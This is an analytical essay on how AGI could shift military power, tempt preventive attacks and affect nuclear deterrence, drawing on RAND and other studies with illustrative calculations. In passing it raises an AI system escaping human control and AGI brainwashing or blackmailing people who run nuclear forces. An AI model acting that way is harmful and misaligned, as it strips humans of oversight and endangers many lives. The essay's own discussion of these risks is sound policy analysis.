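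AI matters here mainly because it makes aircraft cheaper. An aircraft with no pilot needs no cockpit, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The paper estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, the 950 cheap aircraft would cost about as much as 200 expensive ones, so the larger force would win at roughly two-thirds of the smaller force's cost.

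The result depends on the square law. If the aircraft fought one at a time, effectiveness would count as much as numbers, and the 300 would win easily. Small aircraft may also lack the range to reach a battle over the Pacific all at once. The ninefold limit comes from aircraft that people designed. At the same prices, an aircraft would have to be about 22 times as effective (4.7²) to be the better buy. AGI might be able to design one, although that looks out of reach by historical standards.

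Burdette and his colleagues expect the balance between central and local command to change less. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, and better reasoning on both sides does not change that. They therefore expect armed forces to keep mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local commanders choose how to reach them.

They think AI could come to favour the defence in cyber conflict. Attackers have the advantage today because they need only one flaw among millions of lines of code. If AI writes much cleaner software, there will be fewer flaws to find. But an attacker who took over the AI that guards a network could get into all of it. The view that AI could favour defenders is nearly the opposite of the assumption in "The New '90s", though both could be right at different times. AI can search old software for flaws straight away, while replacing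 that software takes years, so attackers could benefit before defenders do. A "splendid first cyber strike" would be most plausible in that early period.

### Hiding and finding nuclear forces

Burdette and his colleagues think AI may help armies hide more than it helps their enemies find them. Many military planners hope for the opposite, that AI will let them see the whole battlefield by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. The researchers describe "fog of war machines", AI systems that would run continuous deception campaigns. These systems could direct swarms of decoys, move troops while no satellite is overhead, produce false radio traffic, and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion.

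Part of their case is that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, so no known method always solves it quickly as the problem grows. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness describes the hardest cases, and computers often find good enough answers to NP-hard problems. A more convincing point is that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have. For example, it can't tell a decoy from a real launcher if the two look the same to every sensor.

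Geist, one of the seven authors, has argued for years that deception would defeat attempts to see everything on the battlefield. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote in *Military Deception* that technologies of misdirection seemed to be winning. Geist later wrote a book about fog-of-war machines, AI and nuclear war.

The contest between hiding and finding forces matters for nuclear weapons because second-strike capability depends largely on forces that an enemy can't find. OpenAI makes this point about submarines in a document on international security, and Geist and Lohn made it about mobile missile launchers in 2018. Burdette and his colleagues don't mention the link to nuclear weapons in their abstract, which concerns how the American military fights, and neither does ScienceBlog's account.

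If deception works as Burdette and his colleagues expect, it should protect nuclear forces even better than it protects armies. A splendid first strike has to find nearly every nuclear weapon, while an army can win a battle after finding half of the enemy's tanks. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker needs three warheads for each, as in one of Geist and Lohn's calculations, for a total of 300. If every launcher travels with nine convincing decoys, the attacker needs 3,000 warheads, more than the United States keeps deployed.

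Convincing decoys may be hard to make, because they would have to imitate a real launcher's tracks, fuel use and crew as well as its appearance. Submarines are even harder to imitate. The side using decoys must also trust them to work. Geist and Lohn argued that an opponent's tracking system can frighten it just by seeming capable.

### Why adopting AGI may matter more than inventing it

Burdette and his colleagues recommend that American forces use AI to support "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Most of this requires changes in how the military buys equipment, trains and fights. According to ScienceBlog, the team concludes that the advantage may go to whoever manages the transition best, even if someone else has the better algorithm.

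Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* gives a general reason to expect this. He argues that how a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Expensive innovations favour rich states. Innovations that require deep organisational change can favour newer or more flexible forces, because established ones have more habits and careers to protect. An innovation that requires a lot of both spreads slowly, and the few states that master it can keep their advantage for a long time.

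Aircraft carriers required both. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the major carrier battles of the Pacific were fought 24 years later. Military technology analyst Scharre (2026) says Britain lost its early lead partly because it gave control of naval aviation to the air force instead of the navy.

Scharre thinks AI will follow the same pattern, because Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones and armed forces take much longer to absorb a new tool. He cites a study by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology, so in most wars both sides had similar equipment and how they used it mattered more. The United States has been slow to adopt drones, for example, even though they are cheap and widely available. Scharre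 reports that Ukraine makes four million a year while the US Army is acquiring 50,000.

If this is right, inventing AGI would not transfer power immediately, because the leading state would still have to build factories, replace software, retrain officers and decide which tasks to hand to machines. Its rivals could watch much of this happening and copy what worked.

However, AGI might not spread like earlier technologies. Navies took decades to adopt carriers, partly because they had to train pilots and commanders and work out new tactics. A state with AGI could copy a trained system in minutes, test tactics in simulation, and use AGI to plan the reorganisation. The OpenAI document warns of a century of progress in military science every decade. At that pace, a three-year gap like those in Biddle's wars would equal thirty years of ordinary progress. Factories and shipyards would still take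 time to build, and senior officers could still resist, but adoption might take a few years instead of twenty.

The follower also needs enough computing power to adopt AI. Scharre compares computing power today to factory capacity in the industrial age, because armed forces need large amounts of it to use AI widely. This is one reason he wants tighter controls on chip sales to China. Pavel and colleagues likewise warn that a country may copy a leading model and still fail to catch up if it can't get enough chips. Export controls could therefore take away the follower's best peaceful option. They are also one of the grievances that push China towards force in "Mushroom Cloud Computing".

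## Would states attack to stop a rival's AGI or to keep their own lead?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. They conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

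Burdette and Demelash's second finding, that the state ahead poses more danger than the state behind, partly reverses a familiar view. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China considers force because it is falling behind, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer any state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. The reversal is only partial because Burdette and Demelash are comparing the two risks. They don't rule out an attack by the weaker state, and an attack by the stronger one may still be unlikely.

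The study first appeared as a working paper in May 2025, and RAND later published it as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The second finding in the working paper's abstract is about "preventive war", which the later abstract broadens to "preventive attacks". Israel's raid on Osirak, for example, was an attack, but Iraq, already fighting Iran, did not respond with war. Both versions give the low estimate for war alone, so it does not cover sabotage or a single air strike that the victim decides not to retaliate against.

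Burdette and Demelash assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues and ask how governments would respond. Their low estimate therefore does not depend on AGI being far off.

### The four variables

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the study in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). According to the passage he quotes, the risk of a preventive attack depends on four variables: the expected shift in power, how well the preventive options would work, what they would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

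The shift in power has to be large and leave the declining state "vulnerable to predation by a hostile rival". Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as Scharre expects AI to do, a state that is behind has time to catch up. Clark contrasts this with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, perhaps so quickly that the military balance changes before anyone can respond.

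The second variable is whether force would work. A government could try to corrupt a rival's training runs through a cyberattack, or bomb its data centres and power stations. Bombing is more likely to work if AGI depends on a few enormous sites, which is why Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres as a defence. It is less likely to work if the important advance is an idea researchers already know, or a finished model with copies in several places. Even a successful strike may only delay the rival. A year's delay helps a state that can catch up in that time, but does little for one that is ten years behind.

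The downsides of attacking include the victim's retaliation, lost trade and the reaction of other countries, and they vary a lot with the method. A state that secretly sabotages a training run may suffer almost no consequences if nobody traces the damage, while one that fires missiles at another country's territory has to expect a missile attack in return.

The last variable is what leaders expect from the rival once it is stronger, which for Burdette and Demelash includes both armed conflict and excessive coercive demands. Around 1900 the United States was overtaking Britain in industry and could soon build a larger navy, but British leaders increasingly saw war with the United States as unthinkable and settled their disputes with it. The German generals who wanted to fight Russia before 1914, by contrast, thought that war was coming anyway.

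These variables work more like conditions that must all be met than like points that add up. If force can't stop the rival, it doesn't matter how frightening the rival is. In a passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash write that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believe that AGI will shift power decisively and irrevocably, that this will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force can prevent it, and that they can avoid a general war that might destroy them anyway.

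### The commitment problem in numbers

War is destructive, so two states that can foresee its likely result should both do better by agreeing on that result without fighting. Burdette and Demelash's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies to AI the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why states sometimes fail to do so, from his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War". Fearon argued that states have private information about their strength and resolve, which they have an incentive to misrepresent, and that they may be unable to promise credibly to keep an agreement, which is known as the commitment problem. He was less persuaded by a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, because states can usually find a compromise on something else.

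A simple inequality shows when the commitment problem leads to an attack. Suppose a declining state and its rival disagree about things worth V in total. The declining state has a probability p₁ of winning a war now and a lower probability p₂ of winning one later. Fighting costs it c. If it waits, it can expect a peaceful settlement that reflects its later chances, worth p₂V. It does better by attacking now if

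p₁V − c > p₂V, or (p₁ − p₂)V > c.

In words, the expected loss from waiting must be greater than the loss from going to war. This simplifies the conditions in the preventive-war literature, which usually also allow for the rival making concessions today and for states valuing the future less than the present.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the RAND study. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100, and each side loses 20 in a war, whoever wins. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning now, but only a 10 percent chance once its rival has AGI. It can expect 50 − 20 = 30 if it attacks and 10 if it waits, so it attacks.

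Both states would prefer a deal. If the rival promised the declining state a permanent 40, the rival would keep 60, twice the 30 it could expect from a war. But once the rival has AGI, it can win a war nine times out of ten, so it can demand 90. The declining state knows this in advance, so it has no reason to believe the promise, even if the rival means it.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why AI makes such promises particularly hard to believe. A penalty for breaking a promise could look large to a state now but trivial once AGI has made that state far richer and more powerful. The state's intentions may also change, because new leaders may take office or the existing ones may come to want domination once it becomes possible. Beijing could therefore infer only a little about what American leaders would do with overwhelming power from evidence that they are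 restrained today.

In this example, even a small chance of nuclear retaliation removes the incentive to attack. Suppose retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000 on the attacker, ten times the value of everything in dispute. If the chance of retaliation is q, the expected loss from attacking rises from 20 to 20 + 1,000q. The expected loss from waiting is still 40, so attacking is no longer the better choice once q reaches 2 percent. Even if AGI were certain to leave the declining state with nothing, that threshold would rise only to 3 percent.

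That result assumes the dispute is about something less important than survival. If leaders expect the rival to destroy their state or regime, V might be 1,000 instead of 100. The same fall in their chances, from 50 to 10 percent, is then a loss of 400, and attacking is worthwhile unless the chance of nuclear retaliation is at least 38 percent. No real government can measure these quantities, but in this example the decision to attack depends heavily on what leaders think the rival will do with AGI. A small nuclear risk should deter a government that expects to lose influence, but might not deter one that expects to be destroyed.

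### When the state that is behind attacks

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive military action and used them to compare attacks to prevent an AGI monopoly with attacks to preserve one.

A state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly on AGI has an obvious motive to attack, since this may be its last chance to act. But it has to decide before AGI exists, when the evidence is weakest. As Mitre and Predd pointed out, even the company that builds the system might not know when it has become AGI. A government therefore risks acting too late if it waits for proof, or starting a war over a system that turns out to fall far short of AGI if it doesn't.

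A separate RAND paper on attacks against rival AI programmes, summarised on an Argentine defence university's website as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, finds that this uncertainty could either encourage or discourage action. Leaders might feel especially strong pressure to act because they can't rule out the worst case. They might also avoid great risks while the size and nearness of the danger are unclear. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the leaders, and may change as AGI gets closer.

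*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* adds that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It also argues that a preventive war is doubtful because cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme and the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons. It says it is hard to imagine either of them going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless activity. Training a model does look harmless from outside, especially compared with a missile test.

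The lagging state also has less drastic options than war, such as stealing the model, smuggling chips or enlarging its nuclear arsenal, and a strike would probably make some of them harder. A blockade or the loss of trade after an attack could damage its own AI programme more than the strike damaged its rival's.

### When the state that is ahead attacks

A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and what it can do, so it can judge fairly well what a rival would do with a similar system. If AGI has strengthened its forces, the state may also expect to lose less in a war. These are plausible reasons for the study's second finding, and they follow from the first three variables.

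Suppose the leading state would win a war 90 percent of the time while it alone has AGI, but only 50 percent of the time after its rival catches up. It stands to lose 40 percentage points by waiting, as much as the state that is behind. But its leaders are more confident than the trailing state's leaders that the shift will happen, and they expect a war to do them less damage.

| Illustrative values, with 100 at stake | State behind, attacking to prevent a monopoly | State ahead, attacking to preserve one |
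|---|---|---|
| Expected share from winning a war now | 50 | 90 |
| Expected share after the shift | 10 | 50 |
| Probability leaders give to the shift | 40% | 90% |
| Expected loss from waiting | 16 | 36 |
| Cost of a war without nuclear retaliation | 20 | 10 |
| Does an attack pay if nuclear retaliation is impossible? | No | Yes |
| Does it pay with a 3 percent risk of retaliation costing 1,000? | No | No |

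With these values, as the study found, only the leading state has a reason to attack, and a small nuclear risk is enough to remove it. Other values would give different results. For example, if leaders of the trailing state were 90 percent sure of the shift, they too would have a reason to attack in a world without nuclear weapons.

The leading state has a motive to attack only if it believes both that a monopoly on AGI is extremely valuable and that it will lose the monopoly unless it attacks. If a first-mover advantage lasts whatever the rival does, the leader has no need to fight for it. If AGI spreads so easily that many countries will soon have it, bombing one of them achieves little. An attack makes most sense when a single rival is close behind and depends on a few facilities that are hard to replace. Export controls could help create that situation by keeping the rival's chips scarce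 and concentrated.

The nuclear record gives mixed support to the finding. Israel, widely believed to be the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In all these cases, states that already had the technology attacked weaker ones that might have been about to get it, and none of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

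The United States behaved differently towards the Soviet Union. It alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some American officers and public figures favoured using that advantage before it disappeared. But it had few bombs at first and poor information about Soviet nuclear sites, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. The United States did not attack, and its monopoly ended. It also considered striking China's nuclear facilities before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it. China today is a much more dangerous target than either country was then, since it already has missiles that can reach American cities.

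Preventive attack is only one way an AI lead could cause a war. RAND lists six pathways in its summary of an article by Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In one, AI gives leaders so much confidence in their new strength that they see opportunities for aggression. This differs from prevention because a confident state might invade a neighbour even if it did not fear anyone catching up. The two could be hard to tell apart in practice, and a government bombing a rival's laboratories would surely describe its motive as defensive.

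*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* shows that Mitre, despite the warnings in his Senate testimony, agrees with Burdette that war is unlikely. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his colleagues at the low end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

### Nuclear weapons as a restraint and as a threat

Burdette and Demelash's two main findings don't mention nuclear weapons, but their framework can account for them as a reason not to attack. Leaders tempted to attack have to believe that they can avoid a general war, and a general war between the United States and China could easily become nuclear. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that states will remain vulnerable to nuclear attack after AGI. If he is right, this restraint would apply to the leading state as well as the one behind.

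Patell and Guest are less sure that the risk of nuclear war would deter an attack. They suggest that a government afraid that its country would not survive might accept some of that risk as "a price worth paying". In the formal model in their appendix, a state that fights loses c, while a state that holds back and is then exploited loses V_B, which they assume is larger than c. A state that is certain it will be exploited therefore prefers to fight.

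The argument depends on that assumption. If c includes the destruction of the attacker's main cities, it is hard to see what form of exploitation could be worse, except the extermination of the population. A regime might rank the outcomes differently from its citizens, since leaders who lose power may lose their lives. The assumption is easier to accept if c stands for a war that probably stays limited, because the attacker is then risking escalation rather than choosing it.

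Real governments are also far from certain. Patell and Guest list three claims an adversary may doubt: that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use that advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. To illustrate again, if Chinese leaders gave each claim a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance that all three hold would be 12.5 percent. An attack would then make sense only if exploitation were more than eight times as bad as war.

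*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the Cuban missile crisis as an example on the other side. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba, and states might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The danger would be greatest if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of self-improvement.

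The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that leaders will risk nuclear war over a shift in power, but weaker evidence that they will attack. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over air strikes, and he ended the crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. The United States was also well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, so it seems to have acted more to protect its lead than out of desperation. A similar crisis over AGI might begin with a demand to shut down a data centre, backed by forces on alert.

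Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the likelihood of war also applies to a nuclear strike on a rival's AI programme, which would be an act of war and so can't be more likely than war itself. The estimate neither supports nor refutes the prediction that a state would threaten nuclear use over a rival's AGI, because a threat need not lead to war, and states have made many more nuclear threats than they have carried out.

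### Whether telling leaders about AGI adds to the danger

Since the odds of attack depend on what leaders believe, convincing them that AGI is coming could make war more likely. Clark calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy. They can inform policymakers thoroughly about how powerful AI may become, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. He admits that most people would find it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but he doesn't think this objection settles the matter.

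In the earlier illustration, a briefing could change the decision about whether to attack. Leaders of the state that is behind put the chance of a shift in power at 40 percent, so they expected to lose 16 by waiting and 20 by fighting. If an adviser persuades them that the chance is 60 percent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 24 and a war without nuclear retaliation becomes the better option, even though nothing about the rival or its technology has changed. With even a 1 percent risk of retaliation, however, the expected loss from war is 30, and the adviser would have to persuade them that the chance of a shift was above 75 percent.

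*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that leaders who think AGI is science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but may also underestimate the risk that an AI system escapes human control. Keeping them uninformed would therefore reduce the risk of war but increase the risk of losing control of AI.

It probably wouldn't work for long, either. Heads of AI companies talk about superintelligence in public, and the cryptography findings of December 2026 gave officials in several countries a concrete reason to take the subject seriously. A government that first hears about AGI during a crisis has to form its beliefs in days, mostly from what rivals and frightened advisers tell it. Leaders who have thought about it earlier at least have time to find the weak points in the alarming claims.

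What leaders learn also matters. Burdette and Demelash's framework includes beliefs about more than AGI's power, whereas Clark sums up the question as whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology will transform the world. A briefing could also cover how long armed forces take to adopt new technology, how quickly a rival could rebuild after a strike, and how a strike might escalate. Suppose the leaders who now expect to lose 24 by waiting also learn that an attack has only a one-in-four chance of stopping the rival's project. The expected benefit of attacking falls to 6, well below the losses from war they would have accepted before the first briefing.

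## Would nuclear deterrence survive AGI?

In the worked example of a leading and a trailing state, a 3 percent risk of nuclear retaliation was enough to stop either from attacking. AGI would remove that restraint if it let one state destroy the other's nuclear weapons or shoot them all down. The volume of essays by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND and Perry World House published in September 2025, contains a detailed argument that this is unlikely, along with warnings that a state might attack because it believed, rightly or wrongly, that its deterrent was about to fail. Only one of the six chapter authors, Karl Mueller, works for RAND.

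James Fearon of Stanford University argues that deterrence would survive. He uses "AGI" for everything from existing machine learning to superintelligence, so his argument doesn't depend on which systems count as AGI or, for the most part, on how soon the technology arrives.

### Why a much stronger state still could not invade

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's army to do great harm to the enemy's population. Fearon adopts the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons removed this step. A nuclear-armed country can destroy its enemy's cities even if it is losing on the battlefield or never had much of an army.

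Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy. A country like that would once have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today North Korea's nuclear forces make an invasion too dangerous, and the thousands of extra warheads in the American arsenal don't change this as long as some North Korean weapons would survive an attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, similarly says in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but little ability to coerce it on issues it cares about.

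If Fearon is right, even explosive economic growth from AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. AGI might still help it take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon also mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region. On balance, he guesses that AGI would favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground where improved sensors and weapons can target them.

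Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

The auction is the part of Fearon's chapter most relevant to nuclear threats. He expects that if a state with AGI tried to coerce a nuclear-armed rival over something vital, the rival could respond with "nuclear risk or piecemeal nuclear use". In his account, deterrence survives partly because the weaker state can still make nuclear threats. He does not estimate how likely such threats are, and he connects them to coercion over vital interests, not to the news that a rival is about to build AGI.

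### Why a disarming strike would remain a gamble

According to Fearon, AGI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons only by giving its owner a splendid first strike or a near-perfect defence. A splendid first strike would require thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people to all work as planned. Replacing the people with machines would add more hardware and software that could fail.

The attacker also couldn't test the plan. A disarming strike happens once, against an enemy trying to defeat it, so its planners couldn't learn from routine operations as the managers of a national air traffic system can. AGI could run simulations, but these would rest on assumptions about the enemy that nobody could check beforehand. Fearon can't see how AGI would produce a reliable estimate of the chance of success. This objection applies even to a strike that would work, because the attacker's leaders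 would have to order it without knowing that it would.

Fearon agrees with Geist that a defender can multiply the possible targets with decoys and other deceptions. A commander can also choose a launcher's next route by tossing a coin in private, and a rival can't predict the result, however intelligent it is. But a good enough sensor might still find the launcher once it arrives, so the commander needs decoys or cover as well.

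An attacker might instead use AGI to break into the networks that carry orders to nuclear forces. Fearon proposes isolating those networks from all others more thoroughly than today (air-gapping). For messages that must travel by radio, he suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make the printed tables look like a sensible precaution, because single-use random codes don't depend on a mathematical problem that AI might solve.

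Fearon thinks that a successful attack on these networks would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Winter-Levy adds that the attacker can't test its malware on the real networks, because a test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. Winter-Levy's co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, points out in the same 80,000 Hours interview that British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister. The captain opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country, and it may contain an order to retaliate.

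Fearon suggests that a state that lost confidence in its missiles might instead hide nuclear weapons in its rival's territory, on the seabed or in distant orbits, and asks why smugglers who can bring in huge quantities of drugs could not bring in small bombs. Hiding weapons this way could preserve deterrence, but someone could find a bomb in a port, steal it or set it off by accident, and the discovery alone could start a crisis. Fearon acknowledges that the steps states take to restore their ability to retaliate may create new dangers.

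Winter-Levy has no answer to some possible capabilities. If AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a country's nuclear forces, he isn't sure what anyone could do, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems. He argues that policy debate becomes impossible if people may credit AGI with any power that physics allows. That is fair, but it makes his conclusion a judgement about plausible technology, not a proof. Geist goes further and argues that no computer could solve some of the problems involved in finding all the weapons, a claim Winter-Levy hesitates to endorse.

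### Why missile defence would not be enough

A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect, track and destroy a land-based missile flying between the United States and Russia or China. AI could speed up decisions and help tell warheads from decoys. But Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike, because the attacker has so many ways around any particular system. Some missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and an attacker who adds more missiles and cheap decoys soon gives the defence too much to track. If a state feared that AGI would take over its missiles' communications, it could program the targets on an isolated computer before launch and have no contact with the missiles afterwards. Fearon concedes that this would be dangerous, because nobody could call the missiles back.

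Cost is another obstacle. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop an underwater drone near a port or a bomb in a shipping container. Both Fearon and Winter-Levy cite Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with drones smuggled deep into Russia.

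### What a 95 percent effective strike leaves

China had more than 500 nuclear warheads in March 2024 and was on track for 1,000, according to The Washington Times (2024). A first strike that destroyed 95 percent of China's warheads would leave 25 if it had 500, or 50 if it already had 1,000. For comparison, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026.

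| Share of warheads destroyed | Left from 500 | Left from 1,000 | Left from 1,550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 100 | 155 |
| 95% | 25 | 50 | about 78 |
| 99% | 5 | 10 | about 16 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 1 | about 1.6 |

These figures are averages, and an attacker could be unlucky. If the warheads' chances of survival were independent, an attacker would need about a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each one to have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 500. They would not be independent, because warheads share bases, submarines and stores. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Chinese submarines carry fewer, but an attacker who missed one could still miss a whole group of missiles. However, China is thought to keep many warheads apart from their missiles, so it might be unable to fire all 25 survivors quickly.

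Fearon considers a disarming strike and a perfect defence separately, but an attacker could combine imperfect versions of both. If 25 warheads survive the strike and the defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 93 percent. If the strike destroys 99 percent of the warheads and the defences stop 99 percent of the rest, that chance falls to about 5 percent. The combination helps the attacker greatly, but 5 percent is still more than the 3 percent risk that deterred the leading state in the earlier example. The attacker would also have to trust two 99 percent figures that it had never tested in war.

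### How certain an attacker would have to be

Winter-Levy thinks an attacker would need to be close to 100 percent certain of success. Lalwani imagines officials telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons. The president would have to believe that the system had detected every deception, and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis.

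Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute among nuclear experts over whether a strike must destroy all of an enemy's weapons to be useful. Most academics hold that destroying 90 percent has little value, since the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the attacker. The American government has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. AI that could find most of an enemy's weapons would therefore matter more to the American government than to its academic critics.

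A first strike can also look more attractive in a severe crisis than in peacetime. In peacetime, a president who orders a 95 percent effective strike starts a war in which 25 warheads may be launched at American cities. In a crisis, if the president is convinced that China is about to launch all 500 of its warheads, the same strike seems to reduce the attack to 25. Chinese leaders who understood this would have a reason to fire early themselves. Fearon thinks a planned attack in peacetime is unlikely and is more concerned about this mutual fear during a crisis or at the start of a war. AGI could make that fear worse even if it never made a splendid first strike possible.

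### Whether a large AI lead could outrun the defender

Fearon's countermeasures take time, because a state has to build decoys, replace communications and move its forces. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. As a precedent, he cites the US Navy's success in tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. The Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, but the American advantage never came close to making a splendid first strike possible.

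*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, gives an example of how much faster the problem could develop. In its scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for decades. Before the last one first goes on patrol, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level that planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

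One route that Pruet and colleagues describe is the discovery of new materials. Superconductors can detect the slight magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but existing ones need extreme cold, which makes them hard to use at sea. AI might help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough when they wrote.

Pruet and colleagues present the tenfold figure as an assumption, not a forecast. Even with a way to detect submarines, tracking all of them at once would require building sensors, spreading them across tens of millions of square miles of ocean and protecting them from sabotage. The submarines' owner could also use AI to make them quieter or design better decoys. Winter-Levy mentions the simple trick of playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Still, the example weakens an assumption behind much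 of the optimism, because a submarine takes years to design and build, and its owner may be stuck with it long after the science has changed.

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, disagrees more directly with Fearon's conclusion. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming strikes have been out of reach mainly because they cost too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. But if AI lowers the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, stopping a missile costs less than building one. Pimpale thinks AI could cut military development and manufacturing costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

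If hardware became that much cheaper, the leading state could afford large fleets of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads. Pimpale believes a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral objection to ordering one. The threatened state could build more weapons, but each new silo might cost more to build than to defeat.

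Pimpale's own evidence doesn't quite support a tenfold fall in costs. In the accounts he uses, from the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales made up another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut 70 to 80 percent of what the companies spend on making and launching rockets. Pimpale expects savings there too, since some components are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

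Cheaper hardware also wouldn't solve the testing problem Fearon raises, and orbital interceptors can't stop a smuggled bomb. Other countries could watch the satellites and interceptors going up and would have years to respond. Pimpale's argument is therefore most persuasive if the weaker state is so far behind that it can see the buildup but can't afford to counter it. China, whose models are only months behind American ones, is not in that position now.

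Governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can read. Winter-Levy warns that AI could suddenly help them use this material much better, without any change that outsiders could see. A rival would then not know that its launchers had become easier to find, but it would also have no particular reason to strike first, since it would still believe it was safe.

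### When leaders think their deterrent is about to fail

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, writes in his chapter that a state on the losing side might come to believe its rival was close to AI that could "instantly neutralize its nuclear deterrent". The first state might then feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even with incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, though most of what he describes is preventive war.

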